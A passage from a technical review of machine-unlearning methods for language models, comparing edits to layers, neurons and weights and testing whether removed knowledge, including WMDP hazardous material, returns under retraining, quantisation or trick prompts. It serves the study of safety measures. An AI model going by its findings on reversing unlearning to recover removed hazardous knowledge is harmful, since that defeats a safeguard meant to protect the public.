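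Besides choosing layers, another way to make the changes larger is to use LoRA, which restricts the change in each matrix to the product of two much thinner matrices. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses it because this restriction, together with a scaling factor, should concentrate the update enough to survive rounding. In its experiments, the unlearning survived quantisation better with LoRA than with ordinary training of all the weights.

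Ranjan and colleagues tested their method against quantisation, paraphrased questions and prompts designed to trick the model into answering. The trick prompts recovered forgotten answers 11.6% of the time with their method, compared with 16.5% for SURE with NPO. The researchers recommend that developers check unlearned models after adapter-based fine-tuning, but they did not test fine-tuning themselves. Their quantisation result doesn't show whether unlearning would survive it, because rounding removes small changes, whereas retraining follows a gradient and can reverse large ones too.

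### Cover layers and re-insertion

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) retrained their models in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*. They start from the idea that unlearning mostly alters a few layers, which they call *cover layers*, and that these filter out knowledge other layers still hold. A cover layer also hinders further unlearning. Once it stops a fact from reaching the output, changes to the layers that store the fact have little effect on the loss, so those layers receive little gradient and barely change.

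Their method, KUnBR, tries to get around the cover:

1. Train the whole model briefly with gradient difference.
2. Add up the absolute values of the forget-set gradient in each layer. Guo and colleagues call this sum, averaged over the forget set, the layer's *knowledge density*.
3. Group the layers into blocks and rank the blocks by total density. Leave out any block that contains one of the last two layers.
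4. Copy a chosen block from the unlearned model into the same position in the original model. Freeze everything around it, and run gradient difference on that block alone.
5. Put the block back into the unlearned model, and repeat with the next one.

In step 4 the surrounding layers come from the original model, so there are no edited layers after the block to hide what it still holds. Any knowledge left in the block can affect the output, and training can recover it.

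The same step may instead hide the knowledge without removing it. The original layers around the block also hold the facts to be forgotten, so training can lower the loss by making the block cancel what those layers contribute. Repeating this for several blocks would slow relearning, because an attacker would have several blocks to undo, but the knowledge would remain in the model.

Guo and colleagues leave out the last two layers because density rises sharply there. They suspect that the rise reflects those layers' role in producing the output rather than more stored knowledge. They also found that unlearning worked poorly when it could change only those two layers. Excluding them is sensible, but it implies that a large gradient does not always mean stored knowledge, which could also be true of other layers where it is harder to notice.

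The density score also has very little effect on which layers are chosen. For a 32-layer model such as Llama-3-8B, the main experiments use eight blocks of four layers and choose six. The exclusion rule removes one block, so the score only determines which of the remaining seven to skip. KUnBR retrains 24 of the 32 layers this way, after a warm-up that changes all 32.

Guo and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's held-out relearning test. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent after unlearning and then after retraining:

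| Model and dataset | Gradient difference | NPO | KUnBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Years | 25.9 → 68.3 | 26.5 → 67.7 | 25.9 → 36.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | 30.5 → 62.4 | 35.6 → 58.4 | 29.2 → 38.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, random birthdays | 64.9 → 80.2 | 71.3 → 78.3 | 36.9 → 43.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, Years | 26.0 → 58.9 | 24.1 → 56.3 | 25.3 → 28.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, WMDP | 26.8 → 52.2 | 41.4 → 49.7 | 23.6 → 42.7 |
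| Zephyr-7B, random birthdays | 32.5 → 46.5 | 47.1 → 55.4 | 26.8 → 47.1 |

The Years dataset, which covers the dates of historical events, gives the clearest comparison because all three methods start from nearly the same accuracy. On Llama-3-8B, retraining regained 42 points after gradient difference and 10 points after KUnBR. The dataset tests knowledge from pretraining, on which most methods fail.

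The results on Zephyr are more mixed. On WMDP, the KUnBR model regained 19 points after the attack and the NPO model only 8. But NPO had removed much less to begin with, and its model still scored higher after the attack. On random birthdays, the KUnBR model regained 20 points and ended slightly above the gradient difference model.

Some details of the experiments weaken the case. KUnBR gave the retain loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the gradient difference baseline, so it could unlearn more aggressively. On most datasets, its utility scores, which should show any general damage from this, are close to those for gradient difference. On Years, however, all four of its utility scores are identical to RMU's down to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. Years is also the dataset where KUnBR had its best relearning results, so there is no reliable measure of utility to go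 with them.

It is also unclear how much the choice of layers contributed. When Guo and colleagues removed re-insertion, the method became plain gradient difference, which involves no choice of blocks. They also compared choosing blocks by density with choosing those near the output, those near the input, or all blocks without preference. Density lowered forget accuracy the most, but they report only accuracy during unlearning, not after an attack. To separate the effects of re-insertion and block choice, they would have had to re-insert randomly chosen blocks and then retrain the model.

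Another set of runs gives some reason to doubt that the choice matters much. Guo and colleagues divided the model into 4, 8, 16 or 32 blocks and re-inserted a quarter, a half or three quarters of them, again on Years. With four blocks, accuracy after the attack was 25.9% for a quarter, 45.6% for a half and 25.9% for three quarters. With 16 blocks it was 24.7%, 50.0% and 15.2%. These swings are larger than many of the differences between methods. If re-inserting the densest blocks removed the knowledge, adding the next densest should not bring so much of it back. The 15.2% is also well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests the model was damaged.

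### The argument that layers are safer than finer targets

*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues for editing whole layers when unlearning. Model editing, which changes single facts in a trained model, can succeed by changing a few weights even if traces of the old answer remain elsewhere, but unlearning has to remove every copy. If the knowledge is spread over several layers, editing a small group of neurons or weights leaves some of it unedited, and relearning can reactivate it. Xu and colleagues therefore call such edits brittle and choose whole layers.

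They extend the objection to low-rank adapters because these leave the original weights in place. On this view, a LoRA update might survive rounding and still be easy to reverse by retraining.

FIT handles deletion requests that arrive one after another. For each request it switches off one layer at a time, by setting its weights to zero, and records how much the loss on the request's text changes:

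$$s_\ell = \left| L_{\text{mask}}^{(\ell)} - L_{\text{orig}} \right|$$

It then trains the attention and MLP parts of the top quarter of layers (8 out of 32). The proportion is fixed, so deeper models get more editable layers. A new request can lead to a different selection.

This score has no retain-set term. Removing some layers damages the model's predictions on any text, so those layers would score highly for every unlearning request, even though editing them is risky. FOM-UL's ratio is meant to correct for this.

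FIT also filters out repeated text and switches between gentler and harsher losses depending on the request. To test the whole method, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models on a dataset of 600 invented documents. They made 300 deletion requests and compared the unlearned model with one trained only on the retained documents. Their *forget degree* is 1 when the two models score the same on the forget set, and falls towards 0 as the unlearned model scores higher or lower than the other. *Retain utility* is the same measure on the retain set.

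| Llama-3-8B after 300 requests | Forget degree | Retain utility | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the forget set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 |
| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6 |
| FIT without layer choice | 0.40 | 0.48 | 64.0 |
| FIT without switching losses | 0.14 | 0.07 | 62.4 |
| NPO with a penalty for changing retained outputs | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2 |
| PISCES | 0.00 | 0.00 | 25.6 |

Choosing which layers to edit clearly helped, though switching between losses helped more. The comparison does not include editing a random quarter of the layers, so the benefit could come from editing fewer layers rather than from editing the right ones.

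The only evidence in these experiments about finer targets comes from PISCES, a model-editing method that removes concepts by masking particular features. After hundreds of requests, the model had collapsed, with an MMLU score close to the 25% expected from guessing. This shows a loss of utility, but it does not test the objection that fine-grained edits leave knowledge behind. PISCES also differs from FIT in its loss function and in how it handles repeated requests, and Xu and colleagues never ran FIT with a mask over neurons or single weights in place of its layers.

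Xu and colleagues rely on the paper that introduced PISCES for direct evidence of brittleness. They report that, in that paper, knowledge removed with AlphaEdit, another editing method, was easy to recover, and much of what PISCES removed also returned. AlphaEdit is an awkward example of neuron-level editing because it restricts the direction of an update, not the set of neurons. A poor result for a fine-grained method also does not show that a layer edit would have done better under the same attack.

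The relearning test for FIT was fairly mild. Xu and colleagues retrained the models on retained text, on unrelated text and on a mixture of the two, but used none of the forget set because they assumed an attacker would not have it. FIT had the highest forget degree after retraining on the mixture and after 4-bit quantisation, and was competitive in the other two settings. The assumption is reasonable for a private address but less so for hazardous knowledge, some of which an attacker can look up. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, by the same first author, showed how much retraining on a small part of the forget set can restore. The FIT experiments are also limited, like TOFU, to testing knowledge the models learned in fine-tuning.

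The argument for editing whole layers is therefore plausible but untested. It is also incomplete, because if knowledge is distributed over the whole model, editing a quarter of the layers can miss copies too. By this argument, the mask should cover as much of the knowledge as possible, and neurons drawn from every layer might cover more of it than eight complete layers.

### Early or late layers

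The advice on which layers to edit conflicts. FOM-UL's results favour middle to late layers, while Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, recommend the first six layers, numbered 0 to 5. They entered their system in an unlearning competition that used two sizes of OLMo, an open model, fine-tuned on documents and invented personal details.

They chose the layers by causal tracing, which corrupts the input with noise and then restores internal states to find which ones bring back the right answer. Restoring states in layers 0 to 5 worked best. The method tends to favor early layers because the noise enters at the input, and restoring a state soon afterwards repairs much of the damage before it spreads.

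Agrawal and Huang also trained different parts of the 7-billion-parameter model with the same loss. The knowledge scores are the share of questions the model answered exactly:

| Trained part | Forget-set knowledge | Retain-set knowledge | MMLU (0.509 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0 | 0.341 | 0.391 |
| Layers 0–5, attention and MLP | 0.147 | 0.946 | 0.410 |
| Layers 0–5, attention only | 0.614 | 0.958 | 0.472 |
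| Layers 0–5, MLP only | 0.292 | 0.839 | 0.477 |

In Agrawal and Huang's experiment, training six early layers removed most of the forget-set knowledge and kept nearly all of the retain-set knowledge, unlike the early-layer edit in Ranjan and colleagues' experiment. It also preserved more retain-set knowledge than training the whole model. But Agrawal and Huang did not train six middle or late layers for comparison, so their results don't establish that early layers are the best choice.

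A layer edit can train attention, the MLP, or both. As the attention and MLP rows show, the MLP had more effect on forgetting than attention did. Training both removed the most knowledge but lowered MMLU scores more. Agrawal and Huang recommend training only the MLP. KUDA, the method from Fang and colleagues, also edits only the MLP. It uses causal tracing to find layers whose MLP matters for the knowledge, searches for a suitable run of consecutive layers, and changes only the last matrix of each MLP. Fang and colleagues leave attention alone because it combines information from across the text, so damage there could affect everything the model does. FIT trains both attention and the MLP.

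The competition results show that a good choice of layers does not guarantee utility. The organisers used about twice as much data for the final evaluation. The 7-billion-parameter model forgot well, but its MMLU score fell from 0.509 to 0.275, which is close to chance. Agrawal and Huang attribute the drop to overfitting on the larger dataset and suggest that bigger models need fewer training steps. Their smaller model came second in its track, and its MMLU score fell only from 0.27 to 0.24, but this small drop is not evidence of preserved ability because the model was close to chance from the start.

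The evidence conflicts on whether editing layers near the output works well. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with KUnBR, re-inserting only the blocks nearest the output hardly lowered forget accuracy, and re-inserting only those nearest the input lowered it slightly more. Yet in Ranjan and colleagues' experiment with FOM-UL, editing a single layer near the output removed most of the memorisation. The two studies used different models, losses, data and measures. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while Ranjan and colleagues measured overlap with the original text. A late layer may have particular control over exact wording, which would make late edits look better when measured by overlap.

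A more serious problem is that a low score straight after a late edit may mean only that the edit is blocking the knowledge, not that it has removed it. This happened in Deeb and Roger's stress test, where unlearning changed only the second half of the model and retraining brought the birthdays back. FOM-UL's edits to middle and late layers could also be blocking text, and tests with prompts and quantisation cannot rule this out. Early edits are just as uncertain, because they might erase an association or only stop the model from recognising the name in the question. In the second case, later layers could still supply the answer once retraining restores that recognition. Agrawal and Huang did no relearning test either. Settling the dispute would require early, middle and late edits of equal size in one model, with the same loss and utility limit, followed by retraining on part of the forget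 set.

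## Editing individual neurons

A layer edit changes every neuron in the layer, including those unrelated to the forget set. Neuron edits are meant to leave those neurons unchanged, but they may be less durable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls pruning concept-related neurons "often brittle", though it says the same of fine-tuning on unwanted examples. Most neuron methods score the neurons, choose some, and then switch them off, turn them down or train them further. Few of the papers that introduced these methods included a relearning test.

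### Scoring neurons and switching them off

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced Selective Pruning, an early method that needs no gradients at all. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on forget text and on retain text, and record how strongly each neuron fires.
2. Compute each neuron's importance for each kind of text. The usual measure is the average size of its activation, ignoring the sign. (Pochinkov and Schoots also tried the root mean square, the standard deviation, and how often the activation is above zero.)
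3. Divide the importance on forget text by the importance on retain text:

$$\text{Score}(i) = \frac{I(D_f, i)}{I(D_r, i) + \varepsilon}$$

4. Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting their incoming weights, biases and value vectors to zero.
5. Score the remaining neurons again on the pruned model, and repeat.

A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. One that averages 2.0 on code and 1.8 on other text scores only 1.1, so it stays in the network longer, even though it fires more on code than the first neuron. Step 5 matters because other parts of a network sometimes take over a deleted part's function. Rescoring after each step worked slightly better than deleting everything at once.

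The main experiment pruned several families of models to remove their ability to write code while keeping their ability to predict ordinary text. In the largest model, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT, pruning cut accuracy on code by about 35% with a 5% loss on other text, or by about 80% with a 20% loss. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from prose. In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons. Toxic comments fell from 1.5% of the model's outputs to zero, and its MMLU score fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

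Pochinkov and Schoots also compared MLP neurons with attention neurons, meaning the single numbers that an attention head passes on. They pruned each kind and measured the largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on other text. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, the gap was 59.6 points for MLP neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. In Pythia, the gaps were nearly equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Pythia's developers trained it without dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout makes neurons more specialised. This is still a guess, because they tested only one family of models trained without dropout.

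They expected pruning to remove behaviour rather than hide it, but did not test this by retraining because of the cost. Their expectation has some basis, because ordinary training can't reactivate a neuron once its incoming weights, bias and value vector are all zero. The gradient for the value vector is proportional to the neuron's activation, which is zero, and the gradient for the incoming weights passes through the value vector, which is also zero. Any recovery must therefore come from unpruned neurons.

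### Turning neurons down with a trained mask

Complete deletion also removes whatever else a neuron did. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, turn neurons down by different amounts in their method, NeuMuter. They give every MLP neuron a factor $s_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i s_i\, m_i\, v_i$$

All of the model's weights stay frozen while training adjusts the factors. The training loss has three parts:

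$$L = -L_f + \lambda L_n + \eta R$$

$-L_f$ is the gradient-ascent loss on the forget set. $R$ penalises the number of neurons turned down. $L_n$ measures how far the model's predictions shift on "neighbour" texts. BERT, an older language model, makes these by replacing some of the words in each forget-set passage. If the passage gives someone's address, a neighbour might keep the grammar but change the street. The $L_n$ term protects neurons that handle grammar and common phrasing, without using a retain set. Finally, NeuMuter keeps the lowest factors, for about 1% of MLP neurons, and resets the others to 1.

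Hou and colleagues tested NeuMuter on passages that GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, had memorised. Average accuracy on classification tasks fell by only 0.1% in the 2.7-billion-parameter model. A rival method that used gradients to find neurons and switched them off damaged the models much more. This supports turning neurons down rather than off, although the two methods also chose different neurons. On TOFU, NeuMuter came closer to a retrained model than the other methods.

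The mask selected more neurons in the early layers, but those neurons contributed little to the forgetting. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, applying the factors only in the first ten layers lowered the share of tokens that the model recalled correctly by 2.26%, while the later layers accounted for a drop of 55.03%. The number of neurons a method selects in a layer is a poor guide to how much forgetting happens there.

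Hou and colleagues tested for remaining memorization by comparing the model's loss on passages it was meant to forget with its loss on unseen text. The gap was below 0.5 for 19 of 32 passages after NeuMuter but for only 7 after gradient ascent, which often raised the loss above that of unseen text. The test uses only the model's outputs, so it can't show whether the passages are still stored in the weights.

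They report no relearning test, and the design suggests that the edit may be easy to undo. If a developer releases the factors as separate numbers, anyone can delete them and recover the original model exactly. Multiplying the factors into the value vectors prevents this, but a value vector shrunk to a fifth of its length still points in its old direction. Retraining only has to lengthen that vector, whereas it can't rebuild a neuron that Selective Pruning has zeroed.

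### Training only the chosen neurons

KLUE, introduced by Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FaithUn*, fine-tunes a selection of neurons. It scores an MLP neuron with activation $h$ by its *attribution* for an answer $a$ to a question $q$:

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(a|q)}{\partial h}$$

This attribution estimates how much the neuron contributes to the probability of the answer. The model computes $h$ separately for each token, and KLUE takes the highest value. But some neurons promote an answer such as "U.S.A." whatever the question. To find them, Yang and colleagues pair the same answer with five random questions, average the positive attributions, and subtract ten times that average from the neuron's score on the real question. A neuron that scores 0.50 on the real question ends up with 0.10 if its average on the mismatched questions is 0.04, and with −0.10 if that average is 0.06.

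KLUE then selects the top-scoring 5% of MLP neurons and updates only those, setting the gradient to zero for the others. It trains with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, and stops training on questions that the model already gets wrong. Since the scores depend on the questions still in use, the selection can change during training, so the whole run may change more than 5% of the neurons.

The FaithUn benchmark asks about famous people and has three answer options, so guessing gives 33%. Training stops once accuracy on the forget set falls to that level. The benchmark then tests paraphrased questions, which the model should now fail, and questions about other people with the same answer, which it should still get right:

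| Gemma-2-2B, accuracy (%) | Paraphrased forget questions | Unrelated questions | Same answer, other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.8 | 86.0 | 79.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 34.0 | 77.6 | 66.5 |
| KLUE | 36.7 | 83.0 | 74.7 |
| KLUE without the neuron mask | 46.5 | 81.7 | 68.5 |

The last row is the whole-model control that many studies lack, and the mask did better than this control in every column. Randomly chosen neurons also did worse than KLUE's. This is good evidence that the choice of neurons made the edit more selective. The main experiments did not include retraining, so they don't show whether the choice of neurons also made the edit last.

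### Sorting components by what they serve

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies different losses to different parts of the model. It calls these parts neurons, but they are whole MLPs and the query, key and value matrices of attention heads. They are the components of a *circuit*, which is the smallest set of components and connections that can roughly reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. CLUE extracts one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set.

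CLUE next works out how the components combine. Some connections behave like an AND gate, where a component needs all its inputs, and others like an OR gate, where any one input is enough. CLUE writes both circuits as a logical formula, adds the conditions that the forget circuit must fail and the retain circuit must work, and passes the formula to a standard logic solver.

Suppose the retain circuit needs both B and C. If the forget circuit needs both A and B, the solver can disable it by switching off A and leaving B and C on. A is then a *forget neuron*, while B and C are *retain neurons*. If the forget circuit instead works with either A or B alone, the solver would have to switch off both to disable it. But the retain circuit needs B, so B is a *conflict neuron*.

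CLUE trains the forget neurons for one epoch on the forget loss alone, and then the conflict neurons for five epochs on the forget and retain losses together. It leaves everything else frozen. Chen and colleagues tested it on Zephyr-7B with the WMDP cybersecurity questions as the forget set. In the runs below, the retain set was SST-2, a task of judging whether a text is positive or negative:

| Accuracy (%) | Weights changed | Forget set | SST-2 | Other tasks |
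|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 55.5 | 72.7 | 62.4 |
| Training on replacement answers, whole model | 100% | 32.8 | 63.2 | 35.2 |
| WAGLE | 90% | 29.2 | 77.1 | 38.4 |
| CLUE | 58% | 26.7 | 91.0 | 38.8 |

CLUE produced the most forgetting and the highest SST-2 score, but it changed more than half of the weights and lowered accuracy on seven unrelated tasks by almost 24 points. Its SST-2 score was well above the original model's, so training with the retain loss had improved performance on the task rather than just preserving it.

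For this pair of datasets, the sorting classified 3.7% of components as forget neurons and 44.2% as conflict neurons, so very little of the forget circuit was used only for the forget task. When Chen and colleagues skipped the stage that trains forget neurons, the forgetting score fell by only 4.5 points. When they trained the whole model in the second stage instead of just the conflict neurons, SST-2 accuracy fell by 26.4 points. The choice of components clearly helped protect the retain task. The main experiments again include no relearning test.

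### Removing a concept from inside the value vectors

A single neuron can also contribute to unrelated concepts. For example, its value vector may promote words about both Harry Potter and trains, so deleting the neuron to remove knowledge of Harry Potter would also damage knowledge of trains. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that edits part of the vector instead.

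PISCES relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of *features*. Each feature is a fixed direction that ideally stands for one concept. Other researchers had already trained such autoencoders on the MLP outputs of the models used. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the same autoencoders to the value vectors themselves:

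1. For every feature, list the words that it promotes or suppresses most. Keep those that clearly concern the target concept, and check them by hand.
2. Measure how strongly each value vector contains each of these features. Select a vector if it reaches at least a fraction $\tau$ of the strongest value found for that feature.
3. In the selected vectors, replace the feature's strength with $-\mu$ times that strongest value, where $\mu$ is zero or positive.
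4. Turn the result back into an ordinary value vector and put it into the model.

The method does not train the model. It leaves most value vectors unchanged because the autoencoder reproduces each vector with a small error, and many such errors would add up.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, one at a time, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium. They then ran a version of Deeb and Roger's held-out test. For each concept they retrained the model on its Wikipedia article, after removing any text that answered a test question. The table shows accuracy on the concept after erasure and after retraining, and MMLU after erasure, all as percentages of the original model's score:

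| Method | Gemma-2-2B, concept | Gemma, MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B, concept | Llama, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 → 51.5 | 97.2 | 7.7 → 65.4 | 99.4 |
| RMU | 21.8 → 79.4 | 92.3 | 8.3 → 93.2 | 99.3 |
| ELM (low-rank adapter) | 15.0 → 85.4 | 89.3 | 21.2 → 103.1 | 98.2 |
| MEMIT (fact editing) | 16.1 → 52.1 | 56.9 | 24.5 → 100.8 | 92.8 |
| AlphaEdit (fact editing) | 24.5 → 79.5 | 57.0 | 73.6 → 102.3 | 80.7 |

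The comparison between PISCES and RMU on Llama is unusually fair because both methods removed almost the same amount of knowledge and lowered MMLU scores by the same small amount. Retraining then restored 58 points after PISCES and 85 after RMU. RMU edits whole layers, so this contradicts the claim that layer edits last longer than finer ones. Xu and colleagues had cited the same paper as evidence that fine-grained edits are brittle.

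MEMIT seems to match PISCES on Gemma, but it cut the model's MMLU score almost in half. On Llama, it did less damage, but the knowledge returned completely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put PISCES's largest advantage after retraining at 41% in the conference version of their paper and 38% in the preprint, which is the source of the table.

PISCES and RMU differ in how they change the weights as well as where, and the experiment did not test deleting the same value vectors outright, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing neurons. Some of the recovery may also be new learning, because the rest of an encyclopaedia article can help a model infer the missing answers. That would affect every method, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

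PISCES depends heavily on the autoencoder. It worked best for concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium. Erasing a concept that required many features tended to lower the MMLU score. This may help explain why the model collapsed in the FIT experiments, where hundreds of requests would have compounded the errors. The method also does not edit attention, so it would miss any knowledge stored there.

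### Where a pruned concept returns

Lo, Barez and Cohen (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tracked a concept through pruning and retraining in three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They first trained each model to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently each one responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task. They seem to use "neuron" to mean an individual number in a layer's output, not a hidden unit of an MLP.

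The table shows F1, a score that combines how many names the model finds with how many of its labels are right. A perfect score is 1:

| F1 on the labelling task | Before pruning | After pruning | 2 epochs of retraining | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

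When Lo and colleagues deleted the neurons they had ranked as important, DistilBERT lost almost all its ability, then regained nearly all of it in two epochs of retraining. This recovery doesn't establish that the knowledge survived, because they retrained the model on the same task they tested. It could have learned the task again, since the original training had taken only three epochs. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did far more harm than deleting the ones ranked as important, so the ranking probably missed much of what that model relied on.

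When the concept returned after pruning and retraining, it was distributed differently across the layers. Before pruning, the last layer of DistilBERT had the highest share of neurons with a strong response to place names, at 22%. Afterward, its share was 9%, and layer 4 had the highest, at 20%. In DistilGPT2 the peak moved from layer 6 to layer 5, and in GPT-2 the concept spread fairly evenly across the layers. A developer who checked only the original location after retraining could therefore miss the concept's return.

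Neurons that took over place names had often responded to similar words before. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight epochs, it responded most to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", and "Bronze" and "Egyptian" were back among its top five. Lo and colleagues warn that the link between old and new meanings is loose, because both measures vary widely from neuron to neuron.

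*Polysemantic* neurons, which carry several concepts, make pruning both damaging and reversible. In a made-up example, five neurons support one fact. Two of them contribute 3 units each towards the right answer and the other three contribute 1 unit each, for a total of 9. The model needs 5 units to give the answer. Deleting the two strongest neurons leaves only 3, so the model can no longer answer correctly, and it also loses everything else those two neurons did.

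The other three neurons still point towards the answer. A scoring method may have missed them because they mostly serve other purposes. Retraining can restore the answer just by raising each neuron's contribution from 1 unit to about 1.7, without supplying the content again. Deleting all five neurons would prevent this, but would also remove the other concepts they carry. PISCES tries to avoid this trade-off by removing only the unwanted part of each vector. It still misses vectors below its threshold, which may be one reason half or more of the original accuracy returned.

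### Neurons that suppress the answer

Deletion removes something from the neurons it targets, whereas fine-tuning may leave the neurons that hold a fact unchanged and train others to counteract them. *FaithUn*, from the group behind KLUE, measured only the unlearned model's answers. The group's second paper, *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), examines the model's internals. It uses the attribution formula $A = h \times \partial P/\partial h$ again, but defines neurons more broadly, counting every number in the query, key, value and output parts of attention as well as in the MLPs.

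Keeping the sign of a neuron's attribution shows whether the neuron raises the probability of the answer (positive) or lowers it (negative). Suppose two neurons contribute +0.3 and +0.2 to a fact. Unlearning could erase the fact by reducing both to nearly zero, or it could leave them alone and push a third neuron to −0.5. The answer disappears either way, but in the second case retraining only has to disrupt the third neuron to restore the answer. Yang and colleagues call neurons like the third *spurious unlearning neurons*.

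With most methods, negative attribution grew much more during unlearning than positive attribution fell. Under gradient difference, positive attribution fell only in the last layers, while new suppression appeared mainly in the query and key parts of attention. Those parts determine which earlier tokens a token draws on, so changing them can cut the connection between a person's name and the facts about that person.

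Part of this growth could come from the measure itself. With two possible answers, the gradient of the probability contains the factor $P(1-P)$, which is 0.0475 when the model is 95% sure and 0.25 when it is undecided. If unlearning takes the model from the first state to the second, this factor makes all attributions about five times larger, both positive and negative. Yang and colleagues count falls in positive attribution and growth in negative attribution, so the larger negative attributions would look like suppression. They do report that positive attributions also grew under gradient difference.

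A separate check avoids this problem by converting the model's state at each layer directly into word probabilities and comparing the right answer with a random wrong one. If the model had lost the fact, the right answer should be the more probable of the two half the time. After gradient difference, it was more probable only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. The model must still hold information about which answer is right to rank it lower that consistently.

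Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference:

$$L = L_{\text{GD}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in N} \big(A_i^{(t)} - A_i^{(t-1)}\big)^2$$

$N$ contains the weights whose attribution is negative at step $t$. For speed, SSIUU computes attributions for weights here, multiplying each weight by its gradient. The penalty discourages training from making these attributions more negative, so training has to lower the loss by weakening positive contributions. However, the penalty compares each step only with the one before, so slow drift incurs little penalty. If an attribution moves a distance $d$ in $T$ equal steps, the total penalty is proportional to $d^2/T$. In practice, SSIUU did limit the growth of suppression, and the model's result in the layer-by-layer check was close to 50%.

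### Retraining on a tenth of the forget set

Yang and colleagues retrained unlearned models on 10% of the forget set and tested them on the rest. Scores are accuracy on FaithUn and overlap with the correct answer on TOFU:

| Score after retraining (%) | Part that unlearning could change | Llama-3.2-3B, FaithUn | Qwen-2.5-3B, FaithUn | Llama-3.2-3B, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Whole model | 68.4 | 52.6 | 48.7 |
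| KLUE | 10% of MLP neurons | 57.1 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| RMU | Three layers | 52.6 | 42.1 | 88.0 |
| Gradient difference | Whole model | 48.1 | 27.8 | 45.4 |
| NPO | Whole model | 18.3 | 23.3 | collapsed |
| SSIUU | Whole model | 14.8 | 4.8 | 31.8 |

The FaithUn scores are imprecise because they rest on few questions. The forget set has only about 33. Yang and colleagues dropped those that the unlearned model still answered correctly, so every method starts from zero accuracy. After they set aside two or three more for retraining, roughly 20 to 30 were left for the test. With 20 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the sampling error of one run is about 11 percentage points. They averaged three runs, which reduces the error somewhat.

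Starting from zero also exaggerates recovery, because the questions have three options and a model that knew nothing would get a third of them right by guessing. NPO and SSIUU score below that level on Llama, so their scores are not evidence that knowledge came back. KLUE (57.1%) and gradient difference (48.1%) score well above it.

Comparing KLUE with gradient difference is the closest these results come to testing the neuron mask. Both use the same loss, and on Llama the two models had almost the same accuracy on retained questions, 81.7% and 81.0%. KLUE differs mainly in using the mask and skipping questions already forgotten. Its score after retraining was 9 points higher on Llama and about 6 higher on Qwen, but 2 lower on TOFU. Given the size of the FaithUn test, these gaps don't show that the mask made unlearning more or less durable. The mask did not prevent recovery, even though KLUE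 can't edit the attention weights, where much of the suppression under gradient difference appeared. Suppression can presumably also form among the MLP neurons that KLUE can train.

Results varied far more among methods without a neuron mask. Gradient ascent, which could change every weight, had the highest score after retraining on both models in the FaithUn test. RMU, which edits whole layers, had the highest score on TOFU, where its model regained nearly everything. SSIUU could also change every weight, but its models regained the least in all three tests. Retraining also restored knowledge after edits to the whole model, so editing a small part of the model can't be the only reason knowledge returns. Gradient difference and SSIUU could edit the same weights and differed only in their loss, yet the score on Llama was 48.1% with gradient difference and 14.8% with SSIUU.

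## Editing individual weights

Editing a neuron changes all of its weights together, though some may matter for the forget set and others for retained knowledge. Deleting too few neurons leaves a fact in place, while deleting too many also removes other knowledge. Selecting individual weights might avoid this tradeoff because it allows edits to only part of a neuron. The results so far depend heavily on whether researchers train the selected weights or delete them.

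### Training a selected subset

An early method for scoring single weights in language models came from Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*. They ask how much the forget loss would change if one weight grew or shrank slightly while the rest of the model readjusted to keep the retain loss low. With some simplifying assumptions, the answer for weight $i$ is proportional to

$$S_i = \theta_i\, g_i - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, r_i\, g_i$$

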